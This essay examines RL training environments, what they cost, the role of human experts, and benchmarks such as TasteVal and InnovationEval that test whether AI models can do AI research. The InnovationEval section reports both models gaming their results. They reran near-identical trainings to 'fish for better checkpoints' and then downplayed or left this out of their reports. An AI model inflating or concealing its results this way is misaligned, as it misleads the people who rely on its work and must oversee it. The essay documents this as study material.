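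Simulations of real workplaces have a related weakness, because they contain only what their author knows. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees complained that people who copy websites for training mostly "vibe code a buggy website" that is of no use. If a model has little information about chip factories, its simulation will leave out the faults and delays that make running one difficult. *Micius-Flash* (2026) therefore builds its semiconductor tasks from real work scenarios that experts have reviewed, and reports that the same pipeline also produced effective training data for game development. Altering real artefacts avoids much of this problem, since the shop's code already contains details that its programmers learned from running a shop. But few jobs outside software create a working product that comes with its own tests.

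## Does environment building still depend on human experts and money?

AI companies still pay people to write tasks and verifiers for work that does not come with its own tests. According to Barber and Denain, the suppliers in January 2026 included start-ups that built only environments and older data companies such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled examples. One founder said these data companies' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a large project faster than an AI company could hire for it.

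AI companies also build environments themselves. This avoids paying a supplier's profit margin, and it suits fields where their staff are experts, such as AI research. Software makers are a fourth source. A company like Salesforce knows its product's edge cases better than anyone building a copy of it. Barber and Denain think some recent partnerships between AI companies and software makers probably include work on environments.

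The start-ups' position is not secure. The Information doubts that they have any lasting advantage, and reports that some AI companies try many suppliers and that individual researchers often sign their own contracts. In July, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported that an older supplier had taken over a newer one.

### What environments cost and why good ones are scarce

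Barber and Denain's interviewees gave these prices, except for the simple website, where the figure comes from SemiAnalysis:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with one supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

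Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. One copy of an app can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads out its cost. With 300 tasks, the Slack copy adds $1,000 to the cost of each.

Demand was moving away from maths. One founder said maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other skills. Coding tasks were becoming more like a programmer's real job, with an issue tracker and a code editor as well as tests. One founder expected office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, to "explode". Buyers also wanted longer tasks that run across several programs.

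The hardest part of building environments is producing more tasks without lowering their quality. "Finding the experts isn't that hard", one founder said, but managing them and checking their work is. Contractors may secretly use a language model to write tasks, and a verifier needs many rounds of revision before models stop finding ways to cheat it. Interviewees also thought that domain knowledge and prompting skill matter more for writing tasks than machine learning knowledge. One suggested that a heavy user of coding agents may know better than an AI researcher what the models still can't do. If these accounts are typical, experts are easier to find than people who can turn expertise into sound tasks of the right difficulty.

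### Spending on environments and on compute

Barber and Denain cite a report that in September 2025 Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. They compared this with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing power for research and development in 2026.

Compute budgets have since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its growth at fourfold a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they aren't directly comparable with the $19 billion.

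Anthropic may have spent roughly 15 times as much on training compute over the year to September 2026 as the $1 billion it had discussed spending on environments. If its total compute spending grew steadily, it came to about $25 billion over that year. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and $2.7 billion on compute for customers, so training took about 60 percent. If training kept that share, it took about $15 billion of the $25 billion.

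The $1 billion is the weakest part of this estimate, since a company may spend much more or less than it discusses. Insiders roughly estimate that companies spend more than $10 billion a year on all training data that experts make to order, according to *Feeding the machine*, a press feature on the data trade. About five companies account for most of that spending. That would be about $2 billion each, which would halve Anthropic's ratio. However, there are no good statistics on this spending, according to the feature.

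### Do cheap tasks waste compute?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued on Mechanize's website that AI companies should pay far more for each task. They expected an attempt at a typical leading task to reach 500,000 tokens within a year, up from about 100,000 in August 2025. They priced these tokens at $15 per million, which xAI then charged for output from its Grok 4 model, because a company that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell that output. With 64 attempts at each task, one training run costs

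500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480 per task

A company uses a task in several research and production runs. Over five uses, the compute comes to $2,400. Saving money on the task itself would then be like "putting cheap tires on a Ferrari", so Erdil and colleagues predicted that companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task and rely less on generated ones. (Mechanize was selling the expensive kind.)

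Greenblatt agrees that a company could reasonably spend about as much on building a task as on training with it, to within a factor of ten, but thinks Mechanize's forecast for the average task was too high by a factor of ten or more. Companies also train on many smaller tasks, which take fewer tokens, and the list price of tokens could easily be three times the cost of producing them. The table shows the cost recomputed on that basis, with 64 attempts in every case.

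| Tokens per attempt | Price per million tokens | Cost per run | Cost over five uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $15 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 500,000 | $5 | $160 | $800 |
| 100,000 | $15 | $96 | $480 |
| 100,000 | $5 | $32 | $160 |
| 20,000 | $5 | $6.40 | $32 |

The number of attempts affects the costs just as much. Erdil and colleagues took their figure of 64 from R1's training, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports 16, and using that number would cut every cost in the table to a quarter. However, Greenblatt agrees that the gap narrows for the hardest software tasks, where an attempt can take millions of tokens.

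Whether cheap tasks waste enough compute to justify expert review depends on which row applies. Suppose a fifth of 1,000 tasks are faulty, and an expert could find all the faulty ones by reviewing every task at $200 each. The review would cost $200,000. It would save $480,000 if each task used $2,400 of compute, but only $32,000 if each used $160. Even in the second case the review might be worth the money, because a faulty task can also teach a model to cheat, but the saved compute alone would not justify it.

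Even when high-quality tasks are worth a lot of money, developers need not spend it on human experts. DeepSeek improves quality by having agents attempt, inspect and repair each task. A hundred trial attempts at 50 cents each would cost $50, less than the cheapest task in Barber and Denain's range. DeepSeek's continued use of generated tasks is some evidence against Mechanize's forecast. The interviewees' usual range of $200 to $2,000 was also below the forecast's "a few thousand dollars", though they spoke seven months before its target date.

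We can't tell from prices alone how many tasks the leading companies buy. Lambert estimates that a current RL run uses about a million environments. A million tasks at those prices would cost $200 million to $2 billion, which a company with Anthropic's budget could afford. Yang and colleagues paid about five cents for each planted bug, and at that price a million tasks would cost about $50,000.

### Patel and Greenblatt on expert data

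In August 2026 Patel told Greenblatt that a huge part of models' improvement since GPT-3 came from experts' judgement, which a data industry worth tens of billions of dollars had recorded in environments and worked examples. Patel argued that it would have been very difficult to make GPT-3.5 better at coding without human experts.

Greenblatt thought that AI companies would have lost little without the last two doublings of expert data. In Greenblatt's view, environments have improved since 2024 mostly because developers have a better idea of which ones they want and how to structure them, and because AI systems now do a huge amount of the building.

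The automatic pipelines support Greenblatt's view that environment building can be automated, but also Patel's view that the judgement behind it comes from human experts. Yang and colleagues could plant bugs cheaply only because programmers had already written the projects and their tests. Coding may have needed few newly hired experts because so many programmers had published their work for free.

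Patel's other evidence was a report that Google would pay close to $2 billion for Mechanize. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026) describes a narrower deal, worth more than $1.5 billion, in which Google would hire some of the staff and license the technology non-exclusively. *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report relaying *Business Insider*, states that Google had completed the hiring by September. Mechanize's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and more than ten engineers moved to Google DeepMind, and the rest of the company was expected to carry on. The Chinese report gives $1.5 billion only as the sum under discussion.

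Dina also lists Patel among Mechanize's investors, so Patel has a financial interest in a high valuation of the company. The deal is also poor evidence about stored expert data, because Google mainly gained people who know how to build coding environments, and the licence it paid for leaves Mechanize free to sell the same technology to others. That fits Greenblatt's claim about the value of knowing what to build at least as well as it fits Patel's. The two claims are hard to separate in software, because the people who build the environments are expert programmers.

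### Why a small share of spending can still matter

In reply to the Mechanize example, Greenblatt guessed that AI companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. The rough figure for Anthropic falls in that range. Greenblatt argued that if a high price shows that something drives progress, then compute must be a much more important driver than data. Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5 percent of the economy, but that the economy would stop at once without it.

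Both can be right, because they are asking about cuts of different sizes. Suppose that progress depends on expert data D and compute C through a formula that economists often use:

progress = D^s × C^(1 − s)

A company that divides its budget optimally will spend a share s of it on data. If compute spending is 10 to 20 times data spending, s is between about 0.05 and 0.09. Without the last two doublings of its data, the company would have a quarter as much, and progress would be 6 to 12 percent lower, which is close to what Greenblatt expects. But the formula gives no progress without any expert data, as Patel's comparison with oil implies.

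Under a different formula, in which AI-built tasks can fully replace expert-built ones, losing all the experts would only mean paying for a substitute. The company's accounts could look the same under either formula. Finding out how replaceable experts are would require removing them and measuring the result.

Data's share of the budget reliably indicates the effect of even small cuts only if companies can buy as much good data as they want at the going price, and neither side believes they can. Patel said that compute dominates budgets partly because it is easier to scale up, and Greenblatt has elsewhere given the same reason for expecting low spending on environments. When an input is hard to buy, a little more of it may be worth much more than its share of the budget suggests.

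### Better filtering and expert writing

Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, tried to measure how much of the progress in pretraining came from data. They published the results on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in 2026 as *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building a model, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public collection of text. They then trained small models from scratch using different combinations of recipe and text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

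At the largest budget Patel and Han tried, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut it by a factor of only 3.7. They describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding the effects of text and recipe explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. The compute savings overlap a good deal, though. Independent savings would multiply to a factor of about 44, but Patel and Han's figure for both changes together, a factor of 1.57 per year, comes to about 15 over six years.

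These models were very small, and the largest run used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3. Patel and Han point out that careful selection of text probably helps small models most, since large ones have the capacity to learn from poor text too. Many improvements in model design are also meant to keep very large training runs from failing, and small runs can't show that benefit.

The data gains came from better selection of web text, not from hiring experts. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 one, UltraFineWeb, selects from scrapes of the whole web, using a program trained to predict which text will improve a model. Machine-learning researchers can test such a filter by training small models on the text it selects. They don't need to know medicine to find out which selection of medical pages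 works better, and an automated researcher could run the same experiment. By contrast, a doctor who writes out the reasoning behind a difficult diagnosis may add something that no filter could find because it is nowhere on the web.

Greenblatt had drawn this distinction in the August debate, before the results came out. By November, Patel had largely adopted it and cited the study in support, crediting both artificial text and filtering. But Patel and Han did not test artificial text or text that experts had written for the purpose.

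The study also gives no direct evidence about RL, because none of its models were trained with it. This is a large omission because, according to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its models improved entirely through training after pretraining. Filtering web text also does not supply the verifiers that RL needs.

Greenblatt suggested a comparison that would address RL more directly. In one version, Mythos 5 builds the later stages of a new model's training using the best current methods and internet text, but hardly any experts. In the other, it has many experts but only methods from 2024. Greenblatt expected the first version to do quite well, but wondered whether Mythos 5 could produce a model more capable than itself. However, Mythos 5 may itself have learned from years of expert-made tasks, so a success would show that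 a company could stop hiring experts now, but not that it could have managed without them from the start.

### Which fields still need experts

Environment builders need new experts least in software and mathematics, because much of the work is public and a program can check many of the results. Experts are still useful for judging quality. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees observed that many solutions may pass the same tests while some make better design choices.

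Small AI experiments are nearly as favourable, and the experts who could fill any gaps already work for the companies that want the environments. A shortage of outside experts is therefore a smaller obstacle to automating this part of AI research than to automating most other jobs.

Office work falls in between. A pipeline can copy a spreadsheet program and check whether a total is right without an accountant's help. The environments it builds are less likely to reflect which figures a firm's managers care about, or how its staff handle an invoice that fits none of the categories. Software makers and their customers hold much of this information, and access to it is not always for sale. Amazon, for example, has blocked most AI agents from its site.

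In law and medicine, textbooks and many court decisions are public, so a model can write plausible cases and a verifier can check the facts. But two competent doctors may treat the same patient differently, and the outcome may take months to appear. Companies will probably need experts to write scoring rubrics for such work and to notice when a model satisfies the rubric with bad advice.

Environments for running a chip factory, managing a company or negotiating a treaty are harder still to build, because much of the relevant judgement was never recorded and feedback is slow. Hiring experts only partly helps, since even an experienced executive may misjudge which of two plans is better. AI companies can instead learn from how models are used in real workplaces, as DeepSeek does. But if a decision's results take a year to arrive, even a company with unlimited money would have to wait a year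 to score it.

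## Does practice on small AI research tasks carry over to the whole job?

AI research also involves decisions that take months to show results, but a program can score a lot of the work within minutes. The table sorts five parts of the job by how well they can be scored and shows roughly how long the results take.

| Part of the job | What can score it | Wait for a score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing fast code | Running time, plus a check that the output is still correct | Seconds to minutes |
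| Finding bugs | Whether the agent finds a bug that someone planted | Minutes |
| Improving a small training run | Loss on held-out text after a fixed amount of training | Minutes to hours |
| Choosing experiments | The best result from a whole series of experiments | Days |
| Deciding what goes into a large run | The finished model, with no second run to compare it with | Months |

RL needs many scored attempts at each task, so it can train models directly on coding, debugging and small training runs. It can also train them directly on choosing experiments, at greater expense, but hardly at all on making decisions about large runs. Greenblatt expects ability to follow a similar pattern. In the August debate, Greenblatt told Patel that AI systems would be "incredibly superhuman" at everything with very short feedback loops, such as writing kernels (the small programs that do a graphics chip's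 arithmetic), and pretty good at the rest.

Greenblatt thought that models could already match mediocre machine-learning researchers, but that mediocre research doesn't help much. In Greenblatt's view, models mostly lack taste in detailed experiments, meaning a feel for which training approaches will work. Automating AI research therefore depends on whether practice at the quickly scored parts of the job also develops this taste.

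### What Greenblatt's environments teach

Most of the environments Greenblatt described to Patel have an AI agent train a small model from scratch. Besides the GPT-2-sized language model already mentioned, the agent could train image classifiers or video generators, or carry out a research idea described in the instructions. Patel suggested an environment in which the agent can use any method but must produce a game-playing AI that keeps improving as it replays the same game. Tasks like these give the agent practice at setting up experiments, reading their results and combining small improvements.

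Chance can make the scores misleading, because two training runs that differ only in their random seed end at slightly different losses. If these losses have a standard deviation of 0.003 and an agent tries 100 changes that do nothing, the best one will appear to lower the loss by about 0.0075. If RL rewards this result, the agent learns to try many changes and report the luckiest. The verifier can prevent this by testing the winning change again with new seeds, which takes more compute.

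A method may also work only at small scale. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is C^−0.050, where C is compute and the small run has C = 1. A new method changes this to 0.97 × C^−0.045. In the small run, the new method makes this part of the loss 3 percent lower. At about 440 times as much compute the two methods are equal, and at a million times as much the new one makes it 4 percent higher. A verifier that measures only the small run will still reward the new method. Developers could have agents test each method at several sizes and score the trend, but every attempt would take more compute, and the trend might still change beyond the largest test.

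Prime Intellect had 18 models compete for up to eight days to speed up a training run on eight Nvidia H200 chips. The company considers this a good test of research ability because feedback comes quickly, but it doesn't strongly believe that the resulting methods would scale or be used in real training.

Some methods still work on a somewhat larger model. In a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce faults such as deception and flattery in a model. Their best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and it outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. This is good evidence that agents can find methods that work beyond the model they experimented on. But leading models may be thousands of times larger than a practice model, and a test at 4.5 times the size can't detect methods that fail only at larger sizes. In the example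 above, training a model 4.5 times larger on 4.5 times as much text would take about 20 times the compute, and the bad method would still look 1.5 percent better.

Greenblatt suggests short fine-tuning runs on larger models, which avoids part of this problem. The agent works with a realistically sized model and learns how it responds to new data or rewards. But the test score may rise just because fine-tuning brings out abilities the model already had or corrects its answer format. An agent rewarded for the test score may learn to look for such gains first. In a short run, the agent also can't see problems that appear only after weeks of training.

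Finding planted bugs is easy to score because the developer already knows where they are. Greenblatt considers debugging valuable, and thinks researchers trying to get models to reason in 2022 would have gone faster if their experiments had been free of bugs. Many bugs in training code don't crash the program but only make the resulting model a little worse, so a researcher has to work out whether a disappointing result comes from a bug or a bad idea. If every training environment contains a bug, the agent never has to make this judgement, and may keep searching for bugs in correct code. Developers could mix in some correct code and reward the agent for recognising it. The kind of bug matters too, since Yang and colleagues found a model's accidental errors more useful for training than bugs it added on purpose.

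Tasks built from a company's own past research come closest to the whole job. Suppose a team has run five experiments. The company can show an agent what the team knew beforehand, ask it which experiment to run first, and score the choice by the results. This gives practice at real decisions, including a few about large runs. But the company has results only for those five experiments. If the agent proposes a better sixth, the company must run it to score it, so the agent learns to choose well from other people's ideas instead of producing its own. The agent may also already know the outcome if its training data included later papers or documents.

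### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but tests only design and interpretation. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the result. The model uses the report to design its next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

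Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new tasks and keep the details secret. The subjects include selecting pretraining data, pretraining language models and making a model resist hostile prompts. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and the same budgets, but without AI help in designing experiments. The best attempt at each task became the standard for comparison.

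The main result is a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks, and multipliers often differ enormously from task to task. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

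The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible if scores level off late in a run. For example, if an expert spends the last 20 hours on a very small improvement, a slightly better model could reach the same score in half the time. The faster trend therefore shows how quickly models are learning to save compute, not how quickly their results are improving.

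The models still had a weakness that matters for real research. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, and an agent that rarely does this is likely to mistake random variation for a real improvement. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model label 540 of the submissions by originality. Most of the better ones combined published methods, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions, of which 72 percent were combinations, 20 percent were tuned versions of existing recipes and 8 percent were modifications. A researcher could therefore do very well in TasteVal without inventing anything.

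To make the tasks more like research without a clear goal, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation data and the scoring method for four of them, so the models had to work out what counted as progress. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had the scoring method. Still, both multipliers fell by a similar proportion, which gives no sign that newer models cope better without a metric. The newer model's behaviour was a little more encouraging. Opus 5.0 often built its own tests from public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly used part of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

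Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the runs, which resembles the tasks a company could make from its past research. Guessing that each experiment would match the one before it gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation alone accounts for at least 0.21. The models have closed about half the gap between those two figures. A model that predicts results well can skip experiments that aren't worth running, which would be especially valuable for large runs. However, all of these experiments ran on one chip, and most took only minutes to score.

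### Rediscovering a published method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, describes early results from giving models a whole research project. The test, InnovationEval, measures whether a model can match a recent human discovery that it has never read about. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to think of a new training method, implement it, analyse the results and beat a strong existing baseline.

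Neither method came close to matching SDPO. Measured generously, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains that came from breaking the task's terms, it achieved only 15 percent. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods available to Sol. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

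Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the ones that scored well by chance. Their records show that they knew this would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only briefly in its report, and Sol left its own reruns out of its report. A company that used such agents would have to check all their work and would lose some of the time they saved.

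Owen and Bye then tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of SDPO, without citing the paper. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper's results, so a lack of ideas cannot be the only problem. This fits Greenblatt's view that many breakthroughs depend on getting small details right, but it also shows that models were not yet good at this.

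Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, although recent models do much better than models of a year earlier would have. Their evidence covers one discovery and a few models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a similar result from a different method, in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers and those papers' authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but did not produce research good enough for a leading conference.

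### How both results can be right

Both studies tested Fable 5.1. In TasteVal its multiplier was about 1.7, roughly level with the best experts given the wide margin of error, but in InnovationEval it failed to reproduce a method it had probably encountered before. The studies set different standards, so the two results are compatible.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with experts who had 40 hours of chip time and mostly combined known methods, while Owen and Bye compared them with a finished, successful paper. InnovationEval's results show that the models could not reliably produce the kind of advance that the field publishes and builds on, and a lab that wants fully automated research needs some of those advances. The results don't show that the models are worse than a typical researcher, because most good researchers would also fail to invent a notable training method if given a problem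 and a fixed budget.

The difference in compute may also matter. An agent with 3,000 GPU-hours has 75 times as much as in TasteVal and far more opportunity to pursue a bad idea, so success depends on deciding when to abandon an approach. Fable 5.1 seems to have abandoned SDPO too early, since the paper shows that the method can work.

TasteVal's separate coding agent is a less likely explanation, because Opus 4.8's multiplier was only slightly lower when it did all the work itself (0.80) than when it only designed the experiments (0.84). But in both setups, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the final test scores and checked every run for cheating. In InnovationEval, the models judged and reported their own results, and exaggerated them.

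Both studies found that models handle random variation badly. Some rarely checked whether an improvement was real, and others exploited the noise on purpose. Training on small research tasks could make this worse if the verifier accepts the best of many noisy results. Environments that rerun each winning method would reward better habits, which would be just as useful in larger experiments.

### What researchers delegate

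OpenAI has estimated how often agents complete its own researchers' tasks without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running models and serving them to users.

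This order is the opposite of what ease of scoring would suggest. A program can measure whether serving code is fast and correct, while judging a training run often takes experience. But serving code has to fit into a large existing system. Many training runs have nothing wrong with them, and an agent succeeds on those by correctly reporting that. Good scoring makes a skill easier to train with RL, but some tasks that use the skill can still be hard.

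OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. This alone could produce a large rise in the success rate. Suppose agents always succeed at 80 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks grows from about a fifth to about half, overall success rises from 23 to 46 percent without any change in the agents. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

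The scoring method has its own bias. In the September report, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That is reasonable for debugging, but research judgement often has no clear outcome, so the tasks most relevant to this question were the most likely to be excluded. OpenAI updated the method for the November figures. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data also needed at least one human intervention.

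OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Agents were doing more in every phase than in January, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of their output. People still set priorities and decided which ideas to pursue and which systems to scale up.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also describes OpenAI's interviews with its researchers for the November report. The researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. However, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights about pretraining for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. This is the best sign so far that agents contribute to decisions about large runs, but it relies on staff recollections, and Codex may have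 helped only by analysing data that a person asked it to analyse.

Anthropic uses a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26 percent in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, though the figures rely partly on Claude's own ratings. By this measure, agents now do a large part of the job, but people still choose and supervise the tasks.

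### High ability is not proof of transfer

As with the Remote Labor Index, these measurements don't show where the ability came from. Greenblatt told Patel that AI companies are trying very hard to make models good at AI research, and presumably already use RL on small research tasks. If so, Opus 5.5 may do well in TasteVal because it has practised many similar tasks. Keeping the TasteVal tasks secret rules out memorised answers, but not practice at tasks of the same type. Jaffe and Sherburn raise the opposite possibility, that companies haven't yet trained models directly for this skill and it has improved as a by-product of general progress. That would be impressive transfer, and direct training could then bring further gains.

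A direct test would apply RL to some research tasks and measure the effect on others. *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* does only the first part. In its framework, a model edits a file, the resulting experiment runs on another machine, and the outcome serves as the reward. In the main experiment, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters learned to improve the training script of a small language model over 495 training steps. It was trained with SDPO, the method that models in InnovationEval had to rediscover. The loss it reached, about 1.025 bits per byte of text, measures skill at the task it practised, so it isn't evidence that the model would choose better experiments on another problem.

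Judgement about whole projects is harder to test, because nobody knows how most proposed projects would turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses researchers' opinions instead. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, a model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with these preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than chance.

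This result and TasteVal's together suggest that a model can be good at improving a measured result and still be a poor judge of which project to start. The comparison is loose, because the subjects differ and researchers' preferences can be wrong. A post about *TASTE* says it is uncertain how well taste learned where results are easy to verify will carry over to settings where they aren't. The post also argues indirectly against strong transfer between benchmarks. If choosing training methods for their results on one hard-to-verify benchmark improved models at other such work, models would probably be much stronger in general by now. This argument has some force, but it is only weak evidence about training on many kinds of research task at once, as Greenblatt proposes.

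An AI company could run a much better test by taking two copies of the same model and giving one RL on small research tasks and the other the same amount of RL on ordinary programming. It would then test both copies on new small research tasks and on decisions from its past projects that were not in their training, including some about runs thousands of times larger than the practice ones. If the copy trained on research did better at the new small tasks but no better at those decisions, the practice would not have carried over to the part of the job that is most expensive to score. The company would have only a few large runs, so it would need to ask about many separate choices within each one, such as which data to include or which settings to change. It could score only the choices it had tested at the time.

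## How the degree of transfer changes forecasts of AI progress

Without such a test, forecasters have to guess how far practice on small research tasks carries over, and that guess can shift their forecast dates by years. If transfer is low, skills that a company cannot train directly will arrive later, and work that needs those skills will slow research as a whole. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how large both effects could be.

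### Illustration 1: untrained skills arrive later

Suppose a model can do tasks that take a person eight hours, and its developer needs it to do tasks that take 128 hours, or about three working weeks. On the kinds of task it trains on, the length of task it can do doubles every four months, so the required four doublings take 16 months. On other kinds of task, the time depends on the transfer ratio, measured here in doublings.

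| Transfer ratio | Months per doubling | Months to go from 8 to 128 hours | Months to go from 1 to 128 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 32 | 56 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 64 | 112 |

The last column is for a skill that starts three doublings behind. With a ratio of 0.25, it takes more than nine years.

Delays this long are likely only when the work can't be scored, because otherwise the developer can train the lagging skill directly. Faster research would also shorten the delays. If the trained skills tripled the pace of all progress once they reached 128 hours, the remaining 48 months at a ratio of 0.25 would shrink to 16 months. Patel's argument that a narrow AI researcher would be enough depends on such a speed-up.

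### Illustration 2: untrained work limits the whole

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI then does 80 percent of the work ten times as fast and doesn't help with the rest, so the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days. The speed-up is

1 / (0.8/10 + 0.2) = 1 / (0.08 + 0.2) ≈ 3.6

A modest speedup on the untrained part of the project can save more time than perfecting the trained part. Even if AI did its 80 percent instantly, the other 20 days of work would remain, so the project could go at most five times as fast, a limit programmers call Amdahl's law. But if a little transfer doubled the speed of the remaining fifth, and the trained part still took 8 days, the project would take 18 days, which is 5.6 times as fast.

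The formula assumes that research always needs the same mix of work. If small experiments became almost free, researchers might run thousands of them and need less judgement about which to run. They are much less able to do this with the largest training runs.

### Are better environments already part of the trend?

In September 2025, Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* that further improvements in RL environments would keep AI progress on trend without pushing it above the trend. Some people expected a jump because companies had so far been running RL on poor environments and would soon have good ones. Greenblatt thought that better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025.

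Greenblatt thinks a steady trend is the sum of many advances, each of which feels like a huge deal to the people working on it. He counts only about two advances in 20 years that clearly broke the trend: large-scale deep learning, starting with the image classifier AlexNet, and perhaps large-scale pretraining, starting with GPT-1. He also argues that even if companies neglected RL environments until recently, moving people to this work would take them away from other work that is nearly as useful. Fixing badly managed training runs would not cause a big jump either, since making compute four times as effective adds only about half a year of progress.

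Models might also learn to build good training environments for themselves, and those environments would produce better models, which could then build better environments. Greenblatt agreed that this loop could eventually make progress faster than exponential, but saw no reason for it to start suddenly, because models would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build good ones mostly alone. Greenblatt guessed that an engineer needs a few days to make a new class of high-quality environments. A model might therefore have to succeed at 24-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, which Greenblatt expected in about three years.

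The best objection in the comments on Redwood Research's blog concerned this loop. A reader pointed out that Greenblatt also expected "substantial gains from lots of AI automation of RL environment construction" before models could build environments alone, and asked why this did not affect the forecast more. Gradual help can bring a date forward by years without producing a visible jump. The objection looks stronger now, because within about a year DeepSeek had agents building and checking its coding tasks.

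Another reader asked whether training a model for month-long jobs would require environments that last a month, and whether a simulation could capture work with real people. These possible difficulties are a reason to expect slower progress in some fields than in others. Greenblatt forecast that models would complete half of month-long tasks in three years, but he included only self-contained tasks that are easy to check.

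A third objection was that Greenblatt's estimate of the compute cost of training on one hard task, $10 to $1,000, was 10 to 100 times too low. The reader who raised it assumed 100 training steps with about 100 rollouts each, or 10,000 rollouts. But a step normally covers many tasks, so most of those rollouts would be for other tasks.

### What changed in early 2026

By March 2026, Greenblatt expected AI progress to be much faster in 2026 than in 2025, having previously expected it to be slightly slower. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 percent, up from about 15 percent.

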